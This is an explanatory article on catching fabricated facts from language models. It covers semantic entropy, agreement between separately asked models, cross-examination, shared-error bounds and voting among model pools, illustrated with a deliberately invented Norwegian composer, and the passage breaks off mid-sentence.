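# Checking one language model's claims with other models: agreement and cross-examination as tests for fabricated facts

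## Fabricated details and the idea of asking a second model

A large language model writes text one word-piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from a vast body of writing. This procedure produces both true statements and false ones, which researchers usually call hallucinations, and the false ones read just as smoothly. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) separates factual contradictions from factual fabrications. A model contradicts a known fact if it names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, whereas it fabricates if it states as fact a specific detail with no basis in the world, such as that Sarah Collins was the first person to travel to Mars. One family of tests for fabrication uses a second language model, either to answer the same question or to cross-examine the model that made the claim.

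Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Halvard Tindeskog, a Norwegian composer who never existed. The chatbot replies that he was born in 1874, studied under Carl Reinecke of the Leipzig Conservatory, and wrote an opera, *Isbruden* ("The Ice Bride"). Reinecke was a real person who taught Edvard Grieg, which makes the reply more convincing. Tindeskog is a nonexistent entity, meaning a person, work, place, event or concept that appears in a question but does not exist. The right response is an abstention, such as "I don't know" or "there seems to be no such composer".

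### Why models fill the gap

Models fabricate details partly because of how developers train them. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that training a model to predict the next piece of text favours plausibility over accuracy. Biographies of nineteenth-century composers nearly always give a birth year and a teacher, and Leipzig is a likely place for a Norwegian to have studied, so a continuation with those details is probable whether or not the composer existed. Developers then adjust the model using human ratings of its answers. This can make fabrication worse, because it tends to penalise "I don't know" and reward confident, well-formed replies. Invented references are a familiar result. The same paper cites a count by Walters and Wilder of citations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models now long out of date, in which 55% and 18% respectively were entirely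 made up.

According to the blog post *Why AI models hallucinate*, Anthropic's researchers reported in March 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit that makes it refuse by default, and that a "known entity" signal suppresses this circuit when the question is about something familiar. If a made-up name set off that signal, the model would not refuse, even though it had no facts to answer with. "Tindeskog" combines ordinary Norwegian words for peak and forest, so it might look familiar enough to set off the signal, though this is a guess.

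The form of the question also affects whether a model fabricates. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave thirteen models a social-media post with a count of likes and replies but no reply text, and asked how people were reacting. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of forty trials when it answered in free prose, and in all forty when it had to fill a required "sentiment" field with no option for missing evidence. The test concerned missing evidence about a post rather than nonexistent entities, but a music database with a required "year of birth" field would put a model in much the same position.

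### How often models answer when they should abstain

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) measured the problem by recombining parts of real names to make 62,411 names for things that do not exist, such as "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names that never appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked 23 models about these names, giving some the full set and others only parts of it, and counted every reply other than an abstention as a hallucination.

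The wording of the question made a large difference. When asked whether an invented event, work or place existed, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain 9% of the time. The rate was 31% when it was asked what the name referred to, 28% when asked where and 14% when asked when. For Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, the rate was 48% for questions about existence and 86% for questions about what the name referred to. Someone who asks who taught Tindeskog already assumes he existed, so that question is the riskier type.

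A model can make things up even when it abstains from answering. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and found false or made-up information in 11, typically about something related that the model offered instead.

The benchmark behind these figures includes no invented people, and the 23 models include no Claude model and none from the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 series. Jung and Gonen noticed that chat products that search the web first often abstain correctly, presumably because the search returns no results.

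Another benchmark, *HalluHard* (2026), found hallucinations most common on niche facts and in detailed claims that cite sources. Its researchers also ran an experiment with 350 short questions, in which models tended to abstain on completely fabricated entities and had more trouble with niche knowledge, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. This result may conflict less with Jung and Gonen's than it seems to. The names they assembled from real parts probably resemble obscure real names, and in their data a model's abstention rate on nonexistent things correlated much more strongly with its rate on rare real things (0.78) than with its rate on common ones (0.31). If so, a model could be about as likely to fabricate details about an obscure Norwegian composer who did exist as about Tindeskog.

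New models do not always abstain more often than their predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, compares that model with Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

### Asking the same model again

The simplest check is to ask the target model, the one whose claim is in doubt, the same question several times. Because a model picks its words partly at random, its answers tend to vary when nothing in its training favours one of them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the word "confabulations" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary in this way in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the correct protein variant as the target of the cancer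 drug sotorasib and sometimes named a different one. Self-consistency is the degree to which the repeated answers agree.

Agreement has to mean agreement in meaning, since "born in 1874" and "his birth year was 1874" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar and colleagues therefore sort the sampled answers into groups. Two answers go together if each implies the other, given the question, and a language model makes that judgement. They then compute the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over the groups:

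SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here c runs over the groups, P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the model's internal probabilities are available, P(c) is the sum of the probabilities of the sentences in the group. Otherwise, P(c) is estimated as the share of samples in the group, which Farquhar and colleagues found works about as well.

Say ten replies to the question of Tindeskog's birth year give 1874 four times, 1868 three times, 1881 twice and 1859 once. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and so

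SE = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28.

If all ten replies gave different years, the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. If the question were about Grieg instead, all ten replies would presumably give 1843. They would form a single group with a share of 1, and because ln 1 = 0, the entropy would be zero.

The grouping step can separate replies that agree. "Born on 15 June 1843" implies "born in 1843", but not the reverse, so a sorter that requires implication in both directions puts the two replies in different groups. Ten correct replies, five of each kind, would then have an entropy of 0.69. Farquhar and colleagues show this failure on a question about the launch of a television service, where some replies gave the full date and others only the year.

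A reply like the one about Tindeskog contains several claims. One method for longer texts splits the passage into single claims, has a model write questions that each claim would answer, and then samples new answers to those questions. In a test on 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 little-documented people, this method detected false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

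### How to score a detector

Semantic entropy gives each answer a score, and a detector is useful if it scores wrong answers higher than right ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

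Suppose a model gives seven answers. Three are wrong, with entropies of 1.28, 0.50 and 0, and four are right, with entropies of 0.69, 0.33, 0 and 0. AUROC is the share of the twelve wrong-right pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher entropy, with each tie counted as half. The wrong answer at 1.28 has higher entropy than all four right ones, and the one at 0.50 has higher entropy than three. The one at 0 ties with two, which adds 1. The total is 8 out of 12, an AUROC of 0.67.

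Using the detector also requires choosing a threshold. If it flags everything above 0.3, it flags four answers, of which two are wrong. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 2/4 or 0.50. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, here 2/3 or 0.67. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.57. Raising the threshold to 1 leaves one flagged answer, which raises precision to 1 but lowers recall to 0.33 and F1 to 0.50.

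Unlike AUROC, precision also depends on how common errors are. If the pattern of scores and the threshold of 0.3 stay the same, but there are 30 wrong answers and 400 right ones, the detector catches 20 errors and raises 200 false alarms. Recall and AUROC stay at 0.67, while precision falls to 0.09. A detector with a respectable AUROC can therefore be tiresome to use on a model that is mostly right, because most of its alarms are false.

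Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task, drawing ten samples per question. Its AUROC averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed over exact wordings. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are all old now.

### The error that never varies

In that small example, no entropy threshold separates the third wrong answer from the right ones, because its entropy is zero. If the target model answers 1874 for Tindeskog in all ten samples, the entropy is −(1 × ln 1) = 0, the same as for its correct answer of 1843 for Grieg. Drawing more samples does not help if the model keeps answering 1874.

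Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They compare the model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most probable next piece of text, with fifteen answers sampled with some randomness. If all sixteen mean the same thing and the answer is wrong, the error is self-consistent. Any other wrong answer is an inconsistent error.

The label depends somewhat on the number of samples. If a model answers 1874 with a probability of 0.95 each time, all ten answers in a set of ten will be 1874 about 60% of the time, and all fifteen in a set of fifteen about 46% of the time. Zero entropy in a small sample is therefore weaker evidence of a settled answer than it looks.

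Larger models do not seem to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Semantic entropy detected the self-consistent errors about as well as guessing, or worse. Tan and colleagues suspect that these errors come from misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they leave the cause open.

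### Two uses for a second model

Semantic entropy often already uses a second model. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?* describes the method as running one model's output through another. But the second model only sorts the answers by meaning and adds no information about the composer. Catching a self-consistent error requires information that repeated answers to the same question don't contain.

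One way to check the claim is to ask a second model, the verifier, the same question about Tindeskog without showing it the target model's reply. This tests cross-model agreement, which is whether models questioned separately give answers that mean the same thing. If the verifier answers 1861 or abstains, the target model's claim of 1874 becomes suspect, however often the target model repeats it.

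Asking a second model works only if different models invent different things, and recent evidence suggests they often do. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) had models match phrases in medical text to numeric codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts. The models all tended to invent codes for the same phrases, but the codes they invented varied.

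Jung and Gonen give a messier example. They asked models about a "Delta Air train crash" that never happened. Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. Mistral 7B described a collision at Los Angeles airport in November 2017. Qwen 3 8B said that no such crash seemed to be on record, but then mentioned a derailment near Atlanta's airport, also in 2017. The places all differ, but Mistral and Qwen both gave the same year, so a check that compared only years would find two models agreeing about a crash that did not occur.

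The verifier also needs the option to abstain. Usman's results suggest that a verifier may produce a birth year simply because the field is required.

Cross-examination instead tests a claim against the target model's other statements. One model, the examiner, questions the examinee, the model that made the claim, and then judges whether the claim is correct. For example, the examinee might answer 1885 when asked what year Tindeskog entered the conservatory, and nineteen when asked how old he was at the time. Those answers put his birth around 1866, which contradicts the claim that he was born in 1874. The examiner can find the contradiction by subtraction, without any knowledge of Norwegian music.

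Comparing answers tests whether another model gives the same answer, and cross-examination tests whether the claim is consistent with the examinee's other answers. A false birth year can pass either test. Two models trained on much the same text may both give the false year 1874. An examinee that gives 1874 every time may also answer that Tindeskog entered the conservatory in 1893, aged nineteen, which is consistent with that birth year.

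## How much agreement between models can prove

If two models both say that Tindeskog was born in 1874, they may both have learned it somewhere, or they may have made the same guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who discussed the same problem for human witnesses in 1946. He argued that if several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because a false story is "one out of so very large a number of equally possible choices". A chance match would be like drawing the only white marble from a huge lot several times in a row.

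The argument works only if there are many possible false answers and the witnesses don't favour the same ones. Whether those conditions hold for two language models depends a lot on the question.

### Open answers

Suppose neither model knows anything about Tindeskog, and each picks a birth year according to its own probabilities. Let p(a) be the probability that the target model gives the answer a, and q(a) the probability that the verifier does. Because the models answer separately, the chance that both give a is p(a) × q(a). The collision probability is the chance that they give the same answer, whatever it is, so it is the sum of these products over all possible answers:

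C = Σ p(a) q(a)

This holds even for two models trained on much the same text. On any one question, one model's random draw doesn't affect the other's. Shared training matters because it can make p and q peak at the same answers, which raises C.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. If both models spread their guesses evenly over 40 birth years, each year adds 1/40 × 1/40 to the chance that they agree, for a total of 1/40, or 2.5%. Agreement on nationality is more likely because models can often guess it from the name. If both models answer "Norwegian" with a probability of 80%, that answer alone adds 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The other nationalities add at most 4 percentage points, if both models put their remaining 20% on the same one.

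How much agreement proves depends on how these figures compare with how often models agree when they know the fact. We assume that models that know the fact agree 90% of the time and otherwise disagree because of slips. Dividing 90% by the collision probability gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which agreement multiplies the odds that the models know the answer rather than guess. The last column of the table starts from even odds.

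| Detail | Chance that guessing models agree | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the models know, after they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 2.5% | 36 | 97% |
| Birth decade | 25% | 3.6 | 78% |
| Nationality | at least 64% | at most 1.4 | at most 58% |

Disagreement between models is also evidence that they are guessing. Models that are guessing give different birth years 97.5% of the time, compared with 10% for models that know the answer, so a mismatch multiplies the odds of guessing versus knowing by about ten. A mismatch on nationality multiplies them by at most 3.6.

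The formula also shows how a second model can catch a self-consistent error. If the target model answers 1874 every time but the verifier spreads its guesses evenly over the 40 years, the collision probability is still 2.5%, so only one of the two models has to scatter its answers. The protection is lost if the verifier also favours 1874. Suppose both models have the spread from the earlier example of ten replies, with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the same four years. They then collide 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 30% of the time, and the likelihood ratio falls from 36 to 3.

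Real guesses sometimes scatter widely. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, university and year (2002, 2005 and 2007). None gave the correct title or the correct year, 2001. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, and it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. These are anecdotes about one man, so they can't show how often models' wrong guesses match. 1 January also looks like a default that other models might share.

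### Which details to ask for

A good detail for this kind of check has many plausible values and can't be worked out from the question. The title of Tindeskog's opera would work better than its language, and an exact year works better than a decade. Kalai and colleagues describe birthdays as arbitrary facts, meaning that a model can't infer them from patterns in its training data, and each person has 364 wrong birthdays for one right one. Models are prone to invent such facts when they appeared rarely or never in the training data, but two invented answers should seldom match.

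Multiple-choice questions are also poor for testing agreement, because two wrong models can easily match by chance. With four options, two models that are both wrong would match a third of the time if each picked at random from the three wrong options. Models also tend to favour certain positions in the list, so Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, calculates the chance rate from each model's own distribution of wrong answers instead of assuming one third.

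Asking for two details helps if they are unrelated. Two matches that each have a 2.5% chance would then have about a 0.06% chance of both occurring. But a model that gives 1874 as Tindeskog's birth year will probably also give a date in the early 1890s for Tindeskog's entry to the conservatory. If two models match on the first date, a match on the second adds little evidence.

Letting models abstain makes a match more informative, provided that two replies of "I don't know" don't count as a match. If each model abstains on half of the questions where it would otherwise guess, two models that don't know a birth year give the same one only a quarter as often, or about 0.6% of the time. The likelihood ratio then rises from 36 to 144, as long as models that know the year still answer as before.

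The strength of the evidence from agreement depends on the answer as well as the type of question. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which a less plausible report from several independent witnesses can inspire more confidence than a more plausible one. Suppose 1% of composers with names like Tindeskog's are Brazilian, and a guessing model answers "Brazilian" 1% of the time. Two guessing models will both give that answer once in 10,000 questions. Two models that have learned the facts, and are both right 90% of the time, will both give it 90 times in 10,000. Agreement on "Brazilian" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 90. For "Norwegian", with both 1% figures replaced by 80%, the ratio is about 1.1.

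Agreement between models proves nothing if each model would be equally likely to give the same answer whether or not it was true. For example, if a model calls everyone with a certain kind of name Norwegian, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. When witnesses are independent given the truth, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the combined ratio for any number of such models is still 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Olsson with a general proof from 2002 that independent reports which are worthless singly remain worthless together. If each independent report supports the claim slightly, two of them support it more than either does alone.

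### A mistake that both models learned

Two models may know the answer or guess, but they may also have learned the same wrong answer, perhaps because one reference work misprinted a composer's birth year and others copied it. They would then agree about as often as models that know the truth, so asking for a more obscure detail doesn't help tell the two cases apart.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that two models both know the birth year of a real but obscure composer, a 45% chance that both are guessing, and a 5% chance that both learned the same wrong year. If their answers agree, then with the figures above, the chance that both know rises to 89% and the chance that both guessed falls to 2%. The chance of a shared mistake rises from 5% to 9% and makes up most of the remaining risk. Asking more models trained on the same misprint would not reduce that chance.

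### Accept-or-reject verdicts

Many checks ask each model to accept or reject a finished claim, such as "Halvard Tindeskog was born in 1874", instead of asking an open question. With only two possible verdicts, two models that are both wrong always agree, so the large number of possible false stories that Lewis relied on doesn't make false agreement less likely. How much their agreement proves depends on how often both models are wrong about the same claim.

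Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work this out for what they call false agreement, when two models both accept the same false claim. For each false claim, E₁ is 1 if the first model accepts it and 0 if the model rejects it. The average of E₁ is p₁, the share of false claims that the first model accepts. E₂ and p₂ are the same quantities for the second model. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA.

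The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is FA − p₁p₂. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). The error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Solving for FA gives

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. The error rates also limit FA directly, through what statisticians call the Fréchet bounds:

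max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The share of false claims that two models both accept can't be larger than the share the stricter one accepts by itself. There is also a lower bound, which matters when models accept claims too readily. If one model accepts 70% of false claims and the other accepts 60%, at least 30% must be accepted by both.

Two models with lower error rates, 10% and 5%, would accept 100 and 50 of 1,000 false claims, respectively. If their errors are independent, both accept 5 of the same claims, or 0.5%. Gorbett and colleagues found an average ρ of 0.26 for models from different families, using one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity. With that value, the second term is 0.26 × 0.30 × 0.218 = 0.017, and FA is about 2.2%, or 22 claims. At the upper bound, both accept the same 50 claims, or 5%.

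With the same two error rates, false agreement can vary tenfold. Of the second model's 50 errors, the first exposes 45 if errors are independent, 28 if ρ is 0.26 and none at the upper bound. The correlation at that bound is only about 0.69, because models with different error rates can't make exactly the same errors. So even when the correlation is well below 1, one model may share all its errors with the other.

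A verifier whose errors are less correlated with the first model's can still be a worse choice if it makes more errors. Suppose an alternative to the model with the 5% error rate has a correlation of only 0.10 with the first model but accepts 15% of false claims. The rate of false agreement is then 0.015 + 0.011, or about 2.6%, compared with 2.2% for the model with the 5% error rate.

Someone who relies on the verdicts also needs to know what share of jointly accepted claims are false, which depends on what people ask. Suppose both models accept 2.2% of false claims (FA) and 85% of true ones. If 200 of 1,000 claims are false, the models jointly accept 680 true claims and about 4 false ones, so 0.6% of what they accept is false. If 800 are false, they accept 170 true claims and about 18 false ones, so 9% of what they accept is false. In a batch of claims about the life of a composer who never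 existed, every jointly accepted claim is false.

### A minimum that needs no answer key

Measuring p₁, p₂ and ρ requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to establish part of the shared error without that knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true, and show both to each model separately. If two models each accept both claims, both have accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, and false agreement can't be lower.

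In their example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so the rate of false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim and so contradict themselves. Counting these 6 pairs directly gives a lower bound of 6% on false agreement.

In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, a mistake that Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. If both models flip, they agree with each other just as two correct models do. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on such a pair would make the shared mistake a shared correct answer without changing any verdict. No statistic computed from the verdicts alone can therefore distinguish the two cases without an assumption about which claims are true.

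The upper bound on false agreement is also weak because, without labels, any claim that both models accept might be false. If the two models accept at least one claim in common in 90 of the 100 pairs, the verdicts show only that the rate of false agreement is between 6% and 90%. The lower bound is least informative for models that answer consistently. Such a model rarely contradicts itself, so nearly all its errors are flips, and the lower bound falls towards zero no matter how many errors it shares with another model.

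If Halvard Tindeskog never lived, neither "Tindeskog was born before 1870" nor "Tindeskog was born in 1870 or later" is true. A pair with no true claim, or with two, breaks the guarantee and can push the floor too high. A sound pair would be "There was a Norwegian composer called Halvard Tindeskog" and "There was no Norwegian composer called Halvard Tindeskog". But if he never lived, two models that both accept the first claim and reject the second make the same consistent mistake, which the floor does not reflect.

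### More than two models

When the check uses three or more models, the error correlations between pairs do not determine the all-wrong rate β, the share of questions that every model in the pool gets wrong. Chen (2026) proves this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*

Three models are enough for the proof. Call them A, B and C, and suppose each is wrong half the time. Suppose also that the questions fall into four equally common kinds. The table shows which models are wrong on each kind in two pools.

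| Kind of question | Wrong in a pool with β = 0 | Wrong in a pool with β = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | C |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | A |

In both pools, each model is wrong on two of the four kinds of question, or 1/2 of the time. Any two models are wrong together on exactly one kind, or 1/4 of the time. Since 1/4 is 1/2 × 1/2, the errors of every pair are independent and every pairwise correlation is zero. But all three models are never wrong together in one pool, so β is 0, while in the other they are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, so β is 1/4. If the three errors were completely independent, β would be 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The same pairwise figures are therefore consistent with a β of 0, 1/8 or 1/4.

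A more realistic way for this to happen is for some questions to defeat every model. Chen models it by supposing that a share π of questions is hard for the whole pool, and that on the rest each model errs independently with probability α₀. For m models,

β = π + (1 − π)α₀^m

If π is 5% and α₀ is 20%, each model is wrong 24% of the time, and the correlation between any two models' errors is only about 0.17. Ten models with independent errors at that rate would all be wrong on fewer than one question in a million. The ten models in this pool are all wrong on slightly more than 5% of questions, and adding more models of the same kind can't bring that figure below 5%. If questions about nonexistent composers are among the hard ones, a larger pool won't help to answer them.

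### Voting for an answer and detecting a fabrication

The all-wrong rate, β, is the share of questions on which every model's answer is wrong. It limits the accuracy of every method that picks one of the models' answers, such as majority votes, routers that send each question to the model most likely to answer it well, and cascades that use a stronger model when a cheap model's answer seems uncertain. Any such method is wrong on the questions where every answer is wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. A method that picked a right answer whenever there was one would reach exactly 1 − β. Chen notes that Ludmila Kuncheva described this ceiling for combined classifiers long before language models.

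The ceiling also limits how much choosing among models' answers can improve on the best single model. If that model is wrong on 12% of questions and β is 5%, choosing perfectly adds 7 percentage points of accuracy.

A majority vote may fall well below the ceiling, even when the all-wrong rate is low. Suppose the two pools in the table judge claims as true or false, so that wrong models always agree with each other. In the pool with β = 0, a perfect chooser would always be right, but a majority vote is right only 25% of the time, because two of the three models are wrong on three of the four kinds of question. In the pool with β = 1/4, a majority vote is right 75% of the time, which is the most that any choice among the answers could achieve.

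When several models are asked about a nonexistent entity, a rule that counts abstention as an answer can select it only if at least one model abstains. Suppose three models give 1861, 1874 and 1881 as the birth year of Tindeskog, who never existed. A vote that must return a year will return a fabricated one, however it breaks the tie.

But a detector can use the contradictions among the three answers. It returns a warning instead of an answer, so the ceiling of 1 − β doesn't apply to it. If each model guesses independently and evenly among 40 years, the chance that all three years differ is 39/40 × 38/40, or 93%. A rule that withholds the answer unless at least two models give the same year would stop 93% of these fabrications, while the forced vote stops none.

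Accepting any answer that two models share becomes less reliable as the pool grows. If ten models each guess a year at random from the same 40, at least two will match 71% of the time, for the same reason that two people in a modest crowd often share a birthday. With a larger pool, the checker has to require a larger share of matching answers, such as a majority, before accepting one.

Withholding answers when the models disagree also withholds some answers to questions they know. Suppose the original pair of models is asked 1,000 questions about birth years. Both models know 900 of the answers and guess the other 100. They disagree on about 97 of the guesses, so only two or three fabrications go undetected. But they also disagree on 90 of the 900 questions they know, so nearly half of the disagreements concern facts the models had learned.

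Detection by disagreement therefore fails only on the part of β where all the models give the same wrong answer. The size of that part depends on which detail is being checked. Three models guessing Tindeskog's birth year will usually contradict one another, but if they guess his nationality, they may well all answer "Norwegian". The vote then returns a fabrication, and comparing the answers gives no warning.

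## Experiments that compare short answers from different models

Most experiments on cross-model agreement use questions with short answers, such as a name, a year, or yes or no, because a program can judge fairly reliably whether two short answers match. They test whether a verifier exposes errors that repeated answers from the target model do not. The experiments use real questions with known answers, so they show how well the method catches wrong answers in general, but none of them tests whether it works as well when the question is about something that doesn't exist, such as an invented composer.

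### Rephrasing the question and asking a verifier

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines two checks: rewording the question to the target model and asking a verifier. One example is the question "Is 3691 a prime number?". The number is prime, but the target model answered no and gave 7 and 13 as divisors. It still answered no when asked again, although one reply gave the divisors as 7 and 19. Because the replies all agreed that 3691 was not prime, a self-consistency check found no problem. When the question was reworded as "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?", both the target model and the verifier answered yes.

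In the full procedure, a language model first writes ten rephrasings of the question and discards any that change its meaning. The target model and the verifier both answer the rephrasings, and the verifier also answers the original question. A language model then compares each new question and answer with the original pair. The comparison has to include the questions because answering "no" to "Does any smaller number except 1 divide 3691?" agrees with answering "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?".

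Each mismatch with the original answer counts as 1 and each match as 0. The final score is

S = T + λ(V₁ + V₂)

T is the average for the target model's answers to the rephrasings. V₁ is the average for the verifier's answers to the original question, and V₂ is the average for its answers to the rephrasings. The weight λ is normally 1, but a user can raise it for a verifier that is strong in the field or lower it for a weak one. For 3691, every new answer contradicts the original one, so S = 1 + 1 × (1 + 1) = 3, the highest possible score. Repeating the original question instead gives a mismatch score of 0.

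In most tests the target model was GPT-3.5 and the verifiers were Falcon 7B and Guanaco 33B, all long out of date. Two tests had 500 yes-or-no questions each. In one, the model had to say whether a given number was prime, and in the other, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The other two tests had 250 questions each. One took them from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and the other from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches.

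The table gives the results with Guanaco, the better verifier. Every answer in the primes and senators sets was false, so those columns show the share of answers that each method caught. The last two columns show AUROC.

| Method | Primes | Senators | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the question | 48.2% | 29.6% | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Rephrasing | 93.2% | 97.0% | 0.813 | 0.772 |
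| Verifier alone | 94.4% | 45.6% | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Rephrasing and verifier | 99.4% | 85.6% | 0.870 | 0.772 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise their results as AUROCs of 99.4% and 97.0% on the yes-or-no tasks and 88.0% and 77.2% on the open questions. But the 97.0% matches the share of false senator answers that rephrasing caught. That share is not an AUROC, since it would be 100% for a detector that flagged every answer. In a separate test with no verifier and equal numbers of true and false answers, rephrasing the question had an AUROC of 0.994 on primes and 0.997 on senators, compared with 0.659 and 0.561 for repeating it unchanged.

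Even these AUROCs may overstate how well the method works. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that called every number prime when the question was rephrased would get a perfect score. Results also varied with the target model. With GPT-4, rephrasing caught only 62% of the false senator answers.

The verifier helped in some tests but not others. Adding it to rephrasing caught 6 percentage points more of the false answers about primes but 11 points fewer of those about senators. On HotpotQA, the verifier alone had an AUROC 0.067 higher than rephrasing. On Natural Questions, it did worse than rephrasing, and combining the two didn't help. Yes-or-no answers are a poor test of agreement because two wrong answers always match.

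Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result on senators to both verifiers refusing to answer many of those questions for lack of information. Their scoring evidently did not count these refusals as mismatches. That would be a bad choice for questions about Tindeskog, where a verifier's refusal is the clearest warning of a fabricated answer.

One of the senator questions did produce a fabrication much like those about Tindeskog. The target model repeatedly answered that Quentin Burdick, a real senator for North Dakota, had attended MIT. When the question was rephrased, it answered that it knew of no senator from that state who had. The verifier also answered that there had been none, but the target model's answers to the rephrased questions had already contradicted its original claim.

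### How much repeated answers can reveal

Zhang and colleagues compared the verifier with one simple way of scoring repeated answers, so a better analysis of the same answers might have made the verifier unnecessary. To examine this possibility, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated the best performance any such analysis could reach in *Verify when Uncertain*.

Xue and colleagues drew ten answers to each question from the target model and measured how strongly each answer implied each of the others, which gave a ten-by-ten grid of numbers from 0 to 1. Semantic entropy and similar methods calculate a score from such a grid. They instead trained a neural network to predict whether the target model was wrong, using grids from questions with known answers. On new data, the best existing method in each setting performed nearly as well as the network.

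The network only approximates the true ceiling, and a more capable one might do better. Still, the result suggests that there is little more to gain from the target model's repeated answers to a single question. Rephrasing the question can get past this limit because the new versions may produce different answers.

A verifier also provides new information. Xue and colleagues made a second grid that compared the target model's ten answers with ten from a verifier, and trained the network on both grids. The estimated ceiling rose clearly, sometimes even when the verifier was weaker than the target model. For example, a weaker verifier helped detect errors by Llama 3 70B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

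In practice, nobody needs the neural network to get most of this benefit. Define the self-distance as 1 minus the average number in the first grid, and the cross-distance as 1 minus the average in the second. A weighted average of the two did nearly as well:

score = (1 − λ) × self-distance + λ × cross-distance

In an example from Xue and colleagues, Llama 3 70B was asked ten times who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". It answered Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea, the correct answer, once. Mixtral 8x7B, the weaker model, answered Chris Rea all ten times. If a pair of answers scores 1 when they match and 0 otherwise, pairing each of Llama's answers with all ten of its answers gives 81 + 1 = 82 matches out of 100, for a self-distance of 0.18. Only Llama's one correct answer matches Mixtral's, so pairing the two models' answers gives 10 matches out of 100, for a cross-distance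 of 0.90. The measured values were 0.183 and 0.922. Weighting them equally gives a score of about 0.55, three times the self-distance alone.

### Calling the verifier only in doubtful cases

Checking an answer with a verifier can take more computation than generating it. If each check in SAC3 draws n answers, the full method needs n from the target model and 2n from the verifier, plus the calls that write the rephrasings and compare the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the benefit of further rephrasings tapered off after five, and they suggest using two to four. A larger verifier also needs more computation, with ten answers from a model with 70 billion parameters taking about ten times as much as ten from a model with 7 billion.

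Xue and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage algorithm. It first draws ten answers from the target model and calculates the self-distance. It accepts the answer if the self-distance is below a lower threshold and flags it as a likely error if the self-distance is above an upper threshold. The algorithm draws ten answers from the verifier only if the self-distance falls between these thresholds. It then flags the target model's answer if the cross-distance reaches a third threshold.

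If the algorithm calls the verifier on a share p of questions, the extra computation, relative to checking self-consistency alone, is approximately

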